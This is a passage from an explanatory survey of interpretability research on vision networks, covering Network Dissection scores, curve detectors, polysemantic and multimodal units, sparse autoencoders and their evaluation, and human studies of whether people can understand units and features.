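Counts based on IoU show a similar trend. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a deeper network that classifies 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The researchers enlarged each unit's mask to 1% of positions and took the concept masks from another vision network instead of from people, so the scores partly measure agreement between two networks.

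One VGG-16 unit matched aeroplanes, with an IoU of 0.09, although no training label named aeroplanes. The labels did include airfields, hangars and runways, so detecting aeroplanes would have helped the network classify those scenes.

The training task affects which detectors form. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because a scene contains several objects. ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog. *Learned Features* reports that in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, 91 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched dogs and 193 matched no concept.

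Zhou and colleagues also tested networks trained without labels on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. These networks date from 2017 or earlier and are much smaller than DINOv3, so newer encoders may have more object detectors.

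Image generators can have such units too. Bau and colleagues studied a generator trained to produce pictures of kitchens. It was a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. In one middle layer, 41 units matched parts of objects and 19 matched whole objects. The generator produced some windows while its best-studied window unit was inactive, so that unit can't be the only source of windows.

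Some units labelled as object detectors may respond to a shape, texture or colour that the object happens to have. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 117 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer changed label. A unit for white dogs, for example, became a unit for waterfalls. The researchers judged that the old and new concepts shared a shape in 47 of these cases, a texture in 31 and a colour in 18, but a type of object in only 13.

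### Rotating the axes

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, so its activations can be plotted as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. Zhou and colleagues rotated these axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The new axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the units did, which suggests that concepts are not equally easy to find in every direction.

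The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If f(x) is the layer's output, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones. A network can evidently classify scenes about as well when its units match few concepts, but ordinary training still tends to align some units with concepts.

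The experiment compares units only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions might still match concepts better than units do. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions.

### Names without a fixed list

Network Dissection can only assign labels from the Broden dataset. It labeled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", which people had described as "horizontal lines". Later methods can describe a unit more freely.

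MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates a phrase to describe the image regions where the unit is most active. It favours phrases that are much more likely for those regions than for images in general, so it tends to avoid vague words like "object". CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, needs no pixel labels. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in any given list fits each image, then picks the word whose scores most closely follow the unit's activation across the images. In 2025, Bai and colleagues published a method that captions a unit's top images and uses a language model to summarise what the captions share.

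An agent can also run experiments. MAIA (2024) uses a model that handles both text and images to propose a description of a unit, generate or edit pictures to test it, and revise it based on the unit's activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to split a unit's responses into clusters and describe each cluster separately, repeatedly checking the descriptions against the activations. These descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in a single pass, but the paper tested units in language models, not vision networks.

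All of these methods depend on what the describing model can recognise and put into words. A fluent description may also be wrong, so it needs testing.

### Checking a name

The most common way to test a unit's label is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested their original Network Dissection labels this way, with 15 images per unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of these labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first convolutional layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the descriptions.

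*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that a name can fit every image that activates a unit and still be too broad. For example, suppose a unit is active for photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not for photographs of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The best name is "pet", but "animal" also fits all three active images, so both get a perfect score. Measuring the share of images fitting a name that activate the unit lowers the score for "animal", but "dog" and "cat" then score as well as "pet". IoU penalizes names that are too broad or too narrow, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

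Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for scores that measure how well a concept matches a unit. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels. The extra-labels test randomly adds wrong labels until there are twice as many. A useful score should drop in both cases. They tried 18 scores on units from vision and language models, and required a drop for more than 90% of units. Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed.

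The share of top images that fit the name never dropped in the extra-labels test. Plain accuracy also did badly because most concepts are rare. If hands appear in 1% of images and a unit detects them perfectly, adding as many false hand labels as there are true ones lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%, while IoU falls from 1 to about 0.5.

These results weaken several published checks. The evaluation of MAIA's descriptions used a score similar to the difference between a unit's average activation on images with and without the concept. In the missing-labels test, that difference dropped for only about 60% of units, so it often fails to distinguish a correct name from one that is too narrow. CLIP-Dissect and the 2025 captioning method relied partly on people judging top images, which favours names that are too broad.

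Correlation was the best measure for ranking correct names above wrong ones when tested on units whose correct names were known, such as a classifier's output units. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the share of top images. IoU is therefore a reasonable way to compare names for a unit, but an IoU of 0.04 is a poor threshold for deciding that a name is correct.

### Curve detectors

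Researchers have studied some units in far more detail than a single score can provide. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. They chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to draw, and partly because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful units.

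Most of the work on photographs concerned one unit, number 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Many of the images that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. Nick Cammarata sampled images equally from each band of activation and, without seeing the activations, sorted over 800 into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. Curves produced the strongest activations, and flatter or slightly misaligned curves produced weaker ones. Curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative values, before ReLU set them to zero.

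Strong activations are very rare, though, and most of the images that activate the unit do so weakly, so the researchers weighted each band by how much it adds to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because tracing the activations back to the previous layer revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may well be right, but they are using the network's own activations to help decide what counts as a curve.

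Drawings provide a cleaner test than photographs. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. When they rotated a curve, one unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. The units are easy to understand, but they don't respond to every curve that a person would accept. Changes to a drawn curve that were barely visible to a person sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

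The weights also provide evidence. Olah and colleagues describe how the curve units take input from simpler line and curve units arranged along the shape of the curve. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small network with hand-set weights, whose artificial curve units respond much as the originals do. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports using a sparse autoencoder to find further curve features at angles the units cover poorly.

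Few other units have received this much attention. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts units into families but warns that many of these are there for convenience, and that some units were studied for only a few minutes. The categories also become less clear in later layers. Cammarata and colleagues describe a unit that first looked like a curve detector with odd extra responses. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better name.

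### The unit for cats and cars

One polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so no single name is right for it, but it would still score well under Network Dissection. If half of its 1,000-pixel mask falls on cats, half falls on cars, and each concept covers 1,000 pixels, the IoU for each concept is 500/1,500, or 0.33, which is eight times the threshold. The program keeps only the higher score, so a slight difference would decide whether it labels the unit a "cat detector" or a "car detector", and the results would omit the unit's response to the other concept.

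The photographs that most activate this unit would show both halves of its response, but not whether the halves have anything in common. The synthesised images suggest they don't.

Other mixed units are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues show one that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white egg-shaped objects. The first could be detecting a single broad concept, such as "four-legged animal", and the second could be detecting pale, rounded shapes. To decide, researchers need borderline images, such as a sheep for the first unit and a white boat for the second.

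Polysemantic units also make it harder to work out how a network reaches its answer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection could represent any of 25 links between meanings. In *PURE*, Dreyer (2024) tries to split such units into purer ones by identifying the parts of the network that drive each kind of response.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

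CLIP has units that respond to very different-looking images of the same subject. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, call them multimodal neurons. Their main example, unit 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and images of his name. They also found units that respond to Donald Trump, Star Wars and the television series *Friends*.

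One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his printed name. These images share almost no colours, textures or outlines, so the unit can't be relying on one surface pattern. This is unusually good evidence that a unit's responses can match human judgements on atypical images. CLIP's training helps explain the match, because the network learns to pair pictures with text, and both photographs and drawings of Spider-Man often come with his name.

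But the unit also responds to photographs of spiders, which people associate with Spider-Man but don't consider examples of him. Its response to written names raises a similar problem, since someone who reads "spider" on paper knows there is no spider there. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP can confuse a written name with the thing it names, and that writing on an object can cause CLIP to misclassify it. The unit may represent a subject and the things associated with it rather than a category.

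*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also compares these units with cells in the human brain, one of which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. In Feucht and Bau, Feucht comments sceptically on this, noting that one of the neuroscientists behind the original finding now has doubts about it.

### Below the strongest responses

The most detailed criticism of top-activating images comes from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 ImageNet photographs. For one unit, 59 of the 60 strongest responses were to Monarch butterflies, so it would easily pass as a butterfly detector. But those 59 were fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set. Another 72 didn't activate the unit at all, and the average Monarch gave an activation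 of 39, against a maximum of 95.

Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. A unit can be fairly selective and still produce a figure this high, because Monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the set. If only a tenth of the other images passed, there would be about 72,000 of them, outnumbering the Monarchs by more than fifty to one.

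The aeroplane unit in VGG-16 carries information about aeroplanes but couldn't find them reliably by itself. Bau and colleagues report that a threshold on its activation separates aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy when the two groups are weighted equally. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the classes are the same size and the unit is right 85.6% of the time for each group, only about one in 85 images above the threshold shows an aeroplane.

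Gale and colleagues conclude that none of the hidden units they examined qualifies as an object detector. They suggest that a detector should at least respond to most images of its category, and to more images of that category than of anything else. Even the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" scored poorly on their measures. They tested units one at a time, so the networks could still represent butterflies or buses accurately across many units. But their results show that 60 convincing pictures are not enough to establish what a unit detects.

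A unit's behaviour can also change between medium and strong activations, as Cammarata discovered in CLIP while labelling more than 1,500 images. Finding such a change requires sampling the whole range of activations, as he did for the curve unit. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a random mixture of units consistently showed heads, but the mixture's IoU for heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

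Sampling the whole range still can't show how a unit responds to images that the dataset lacks. For example, a dataset without X-rays of hands can't show whether a hand unit responds to them. Similarly, Broden has no label for the contrast between fine detail and blur that some InceptionV1 units detect, so Network Dissection would either mislabel those units or count them as matching nothing. Some of the 193 unmatched units in VGG may detect concepts that have names but aren't on Broden's list.

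## Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has units, the directions in activation space that represent those features should be easier to interpret than individual units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are widely used to look for these directions.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent three features, for hands, wheels and leaves. The three directions fit best when they are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for hands, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for leaves. Activations can be negative here because they are taken before ReLU. When a picture contains two of these things, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions.

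| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Hand code | Wheel code | Leaf code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaf | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hand and wheel | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit 1 gives −0.5 for both wheels and leaves. Unit 2 gives 0.87 for a wheel with or without a hand present. Someone inspecting either unit alone would find it polysemantic.

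To get the last three columns, multiply the two activations by the matching components of each direction, add the products and set negative totals to zero. For the wheel picture, the wheel direction gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, while the hand and leaf directions both give −0.5, which becomes zero. The resulting code has three numbers instead of two, and each corresponds to one feature. When two features are active at once, the code shows the correct two, but at half strength.

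Like the pentagon arrangement, this relies on few features being active together. The activations (1, 0) could also come from a hand at strength 2 with a wheel and a leaf each at strength 1, but the code excludes that combination because it uses three features when one is enough. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the units give (0, 0), the same as for a blank picture.

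### Training the autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. It takes the activations x from one layer, turns them into a longer code z, and tries to rebuild x from that code. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the common TopK version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder, W_enc, computes a score for every feature. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero, so with K = 2, scores of 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9 become 3.1, 0, 2.4 and 0. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction per feature, and together these directions form the dictionary. It multiplies each direction by its score, adds them up and adds back the offset b. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss:

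L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Training the SAE doesn't change the original network. It also uses no labels, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the SAE's features match human concepts.

Older SAEs use ReLU instead of TopK and push most scores to zero with a loss penalty proportional to their sum. BatchTopK, a newer variant, keeps the n × K largest scores across a batch of n inputs, so a crowded picture can use more features than an empty one. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations first with a small group of features and then with progressively larger groups, which encourages the first group to cover the most general properties.

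A small K gives cleaner features but a worse reconstruction. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. The reconstruction accounted for 31.3% of the variation in the activations with K = 1 and 74.9% with K = 50. They chose K = 20, which gave 66.8%, so the features they studied left out about a third of the variation.

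The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, usually as a multiple of the number of units. For a CLIP layer with 1,024 units, a multiple of 64 gives 65,536 features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that researchers haven't settled on the right value for either setting in vision transformers. The network doesn't come with a list of its features, so researchers have no correct count to compare the dictionary's size with.

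Large dictionaries often contain dead features, which never activate. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes the usual remedy. During training, the program picks the dead features with the highest scores and uses them to reconstruct the error, x − x̂, left by the live features. A second loss measures how well they do this, and reducing it moves them towards something the rest of the dictionary has missed.

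### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE starts from random weights, and the features it learns depend heavily on them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity within each pair. Two runs that learned identical directions would score 1, but TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored about 0.5.

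Fel and colleagues take the average cosine of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features recur when the seed changes and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Their own example is a partial match. The second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine of 0.58 with its closest match in another run, an angle of about 55 degrees.

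To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues restrict where a direction can point. In an archetypal SAE, every direction is a weighted average of activations from real images, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this. They report that the restriction makes dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods, without making the reconstruction worse. Features that stay the same across training runs are easier to study, but they could still be meaningless.

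### What SAEs have found in vision networks

InceptionV1's curve detectors were a natural first test because researchers already knew how they should behave. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the features on drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used to test individual units. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at angles that no unit covered, which suggests that the network represents those curves across several units.

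Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. She suspected the double-curve feature was an SAE error, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that a setting the researcher chose partly determines whether the network appears to have a double-curve feature.

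She looked at random examples from ten bands of activation, rather than just the strongest, so her descriptions avoid the main weakness of top-activating images. But she presents them as illustrations and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how often SAEs succeed.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes far more features, 6,600 in all, from every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained as a classifier. The classifier's features progress from colours and lines to parts and objects, much as the units of convolutional networks do. Its second layer has curve features that together cover every angle. Other features respond to a position in the image, such as a particular row of patches. One early feature detects L-shaped corners when they line up with the grid of patches, but not when they are split between patches. A person would call both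 corners, so this feature is easy to name but narrower than the human concept.

A later feature in the same network responds to the foreheads of various animals, which look different from one another. CLIP has more abstract features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal. The pictures that activate each feature look very different, so these features are some evidence of agreement with human concepts on unusual images. Damaged metal is a doubtful case, since metal can be damaged without a crash.

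Stevens and colleagues searched for the same features in DINOv2, which learns without text. The nearest match for Brazil responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. They also found no reliable feature for crashes. They conclude that learning from language gives CLIP cultural knowledge that purely visual training doesn't provide. That is plausible, because captions often name countries, but the instability of SAEs weakens the evidence. A feature that is missing from one DINOv2 dictionary might turn up in a dictionary trained from another seed, or be spread over several features.

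### Do SAE features respond to one thing?

Pach and colleagues tried to measure how mixed a feature is without relying on examples. Their monosemanticity score uses a separate network, DINOv2, to measure the similarity of every pair of images in a large set. A feature's score is the average similarity, weighted toward pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. The score is high for a feature that responds only to koalas and low for one that responds to both mobile phones and rulers.

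In the CLIP layers that Pach and colleagues tested, no original unit scored above 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features scored better than the units did. The score also corresponds to human judgments. Participants saw two sets of 16 top-activating images and were asked which looked more focused on the same thing. The majority chose the higher-scoring set 79.0% of the time.

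The comparison probably exaggerates how mixed the units are. The score rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a unit's activations are spread evenly on both sides of zero, an ordinary photograph gets a value near 0.5, as though the unit were half active on it. Almost every pair of images then contributes to the score, which ends up close to the similarity of two random photographs. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so it avoids this problem whether or not it is meaningful.

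The score can also overstate how well a feature matches a concept. A feature that responds to only two nearly identical photographs of a koala would score close to 1, although it misses every other koala.

Ro and colleagues point out that even a feature that responds to every dog could be responding only to fur, rather than combining evidence from the whole animal. They take two overlapping crops of an image, shifted by one patch, and measure how far the feature's activation moves within the shared area. If the activation barely moves, the feature depends mainly on local detail, while larger movements indicate that it depends more on the rest of the image. This helps distinguish a feature that responds to a patch of fur from one that responds to a whole scene, but it can't show that a feature represents the parts of a dog in the right arrangement.

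### Why sparse directions need not be human concepts

The usual justification for SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, examine, a network's activations are sums over a large set of nearly perpendicular directions, and each direction corresponds to a concept that people can understand. The first half of the hypothesis gives three conditions that a program can check:

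- the dictionary has many more features than the layer has units;
- the cosine between any two directions is close to zero;
- only a few features are active for each input.

Chiaburu and colleagues argue that these conditions may be necessary but are not sufficient. None of them refers to people, so a dictionary could satisfy all three without containing a single human concept.

Near-perpendicular directions are especially easy to get. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, so a dictionary of meaningless random directions would come close to passing the test.

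Sparsity forces the SAE to find patterns that recur in the activations, but the patterns that give the shortest code aren't always the ones people name. Suppose nearly every picture of a hand also contains a wrist. Separate hand and wrist features would take up two of the K features that can be active at once. Combining them would leave room for another feature that reduces the reconstruction error elsewhere. Training will therefore tend to merge them, even if the network itself represents hands and wrists separately.

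Something similar can happen with general and specific concepts. A Dalmatian could activate both a "dog" feature and a "Dalmatian" feature, but the code is shorter if the Dalmatian direction includes everything about being a dog and the "dog" feature does not activate. The "dog" feature then responds to all dogs except Dalmatians. Its top-activating images would all be dogs, so nobody would notice the gap without looking for it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, call the merging of features "composition" and this kind of gap "absorption". They also describe "splitting", in which one concept breaks into several narrower features.

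Some concepts may span more than one direction. For example, the angle of a curve changes continuously, but an SAE divides it into separate features for different angles. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that concepts can be multidimensional and that SAEs should be judged on groups of features rather than individual ones.

### Comparing features with human labels

Klotz and colleagues tested SAE features against existing human labels for photographs. They used CUB, which has birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly or a particular wing colour, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP's and DINOv2's vectors for whole images.

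For each label, a program looks for the feature whose activating images best match the labelled ones. The score, F1, combines the fraction of activating images that have the label with the fraction of labelled images that activate the feature, so a feature that responds to only a few striped birds can't score well. Because a concept may be split across features, the program can add a second and third feature, counting an image as a match if any of them is active. Matching with up to three features consistently worked better than matching with one, which suggests that many of these concepts are spread over several features.

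Even a good match between a feature and an attribute could be accidental. Berries might appear in most photographs of one kind of bird, so a feature that responds to berries would also match the bird's markings. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change only one attribute in a photograph, such as making a plain belly striped or removing an umbrella from a street. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye. Then they recorded whether adding an attribute switched on the features matched to it, and whether removing an attribute switched its features off.

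They ran the same tests on two random baselines: an SAE with random weights, and activations that were random numbers. The label-matching scores fell clearly in both cases, and the scores on the edited images fell to nearly zero. So trained SAEs do contain information about human concepts that chance doesn't explain. But the average monosemanticity score was barely different between the trained SAEs and either baseline. Pach and colleagues designed the score for single features, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging it over a whole SAE is a different use. Even so, a high average is little evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

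The baselines also show why large dictionaries can look better than they are. An untrained SAE matches more labels as it grows, because having more features makes chance matches more likely. Klotz and colleagues subtract this effect from their matching scores, but the two tests still give different results for large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs trained on the birds, matching kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

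None of the SAEs trained on the bird photographs came close to a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained on labelled examples to detect one attribute. A probe's weights define a direction, so CLIP's vector space has directions that predict these attributes fairly well, but the SAEs don't recover most of them as separate features.

The share of concepts an SAE covers depends a lot on which list of concepts is used. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used CLIP-Dissect to name the 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP. The names covered 96.3% of the concepts in Broden, the dataset used for Network Dissection, but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. If every feature must take one of Broden's 1,197 names, there are about 55 features for each name, so most names will probably go to some feature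 even if the fit is poor. The figure for English words is low partly because many common words don't describe anything visible.

Two lists of concepts related to ImageNet are a fairer test, because the SAE was trained on ImageNet photographs. It missed 27% of one list and 45% of the other. Kulkarni and colleagues replace the least useful features with new ones trained on concepts that the user specifies. This makes the SAE more practical, but the new features aren't evidence that the network would have separated those concepts if the user hadn't specified them.

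### When the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the usual ways of scoring an SAE with an automated explanation score to see whether they agree. The explanation score measures how well a description of a feature predicts its activations. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over each image. A language model uses the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature to propose a description of what the feature responds to. It then predicts the feature's activation in every square of ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, using only that description and the new images' captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

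The tests covered 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three vision networks and three sets of photographs. Every SAE reconstructed its activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation. But the average explanation scores ranged from just 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether anyone can describe the features.

The paper's abstract states that the established metrics correlate neither with one another nor with the explanation score. In the results, however, three pairs of metrics did correlate strongly. All three pairs measured the structure of the code and dictionary, and two of the correlations went in the opposite direction from what the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. For example, the SAEs with the sparsest codes tended to have directions further from perpendicular. The results still support the central finding that the monosemanticity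 and explanation scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the structural measures.

Sparsity may still be related to legibility. Many of these SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half of the features active at a time in the ReLU design and about a fifth in the TopK design. Only the third design, with 0.8% active, resembled the SAEs in most other studies. Averaged over the nine combinations for each design, the explanation score was 0.26 for the ReLU SAEs, 0.08 for TopK and 0.35 for the sparsest. The score therefore fell and then rose as sparsity increased, a pattern that a correlation coefficient doesn't capture. With only three designs, the effect of sparsity is also hard to separate from other differences between them.

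The explanation score relies on captions, which leave out much of what is in a picture, so a feature for a subtle texture could score badly because the captioning model never mentioned the texture. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, which shows that the score measures something real. But the check against human judgement involved only two features, 14 usable images and 16 people. The correlation with people's scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

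### The case for SAEs

People who use SAEs could reply that SAE features don't have to be perfect to be an improvement on single units, which are the alternative. The best support comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated how understandable each item was in a random mixture of units and features, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features clearly easier to understand in every layer. These ratings measure whether people felt they could tell what a feature responds to, so they are evidence that the features are understandable, not that they match human concepts.

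A second reply is that a feature's name can be tested as a hypothesis. Stevens and colleagues do this by suppressing the feature and observing what the network does. An unstable dictionary can still provide useful hypotheses, but not a complete list of what the network has learned.

Comparisons with labels may also be too strict, because they don't count concepts that an SAE finds but the labels leave out. In the middle layers of vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes features for the narrow space between two objects and for vanishing points. People can recognise both with some effort, but neither would match any of the labels for birds.

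## Tests of whether people can understand the features

When people rate a feature as easy to understand, they report an impression, which may be wrong. Since 2020, researchers have also used tasks with correct answers, in which they show people examples of what activates a unit or feature, then ask them to predict how it responds to an image they haven't seen. Correct predictions are better evidence that people can understand the feature than high ratings are.

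### Picking the image that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict what a unit does. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought strongly activates the channel. They rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

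In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% when they were synthesised images, and close to 50% with no examples. On trials they got right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthesised images. Experts did no better than laypeople. Units chosen as especially clear were hardly easier than randomly chosen ones, so the pictures in publications may be more typical than critics had suspected.

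The task arguably gives photographs an unfair advantage, since the answer is always a photograph too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how networks handle natural images, but the task doesn't test what synthesised images are supposed to do best, which is to separate things that occur together. Someone who mistakenly thinks a dumbbell unit responds to arms will still pick the right photograph if it shows an arm lifting a dumbbell.

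### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that supposed strength in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1, made two copies, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, one square might cover the eyes and the other some grass.

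The study recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also did the task. Different groups saw synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or no examples. Without examples, people were right 60% of the time. Every kind of example raised this to 66–68%, with no significant difference between the kinds. The two researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

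Two rules that use no information about the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer part of the picture. The examples therefore improved accuracy by only a few percentage points over a sensible guess.

The task itself may partly explain the low scores. A square of fixed size can't hide an eye without hiding some of the fur around it, and people did better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. Some units were also much easier than others. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that synthesised images are better than photographs at showing what makes a unit respond.

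### Nine networks of different sizes

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-image task to test whether larger networks have more legible units, which might be expected because more units leave less need for superposition. The nine networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

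With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for every network, and few of the differences between networks were significant. People scored lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than for InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old at the time. Units were no easier to understand in networks that classified ImageNet more accurately, or in networks whose decisions were more like people's. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did for every network tested with both.

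A score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two photographs in the middle came from the extremes of the unit's range. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning that only one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly, scores dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthesised images.

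The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so nothing suggested that the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate kind of response. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder one. Gale and colleagues had found that a unit's 60 strongest responses can be a poor guide to the rest, and people who had studied the strongest responses in this test had the same problem.

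### Units compared with directions

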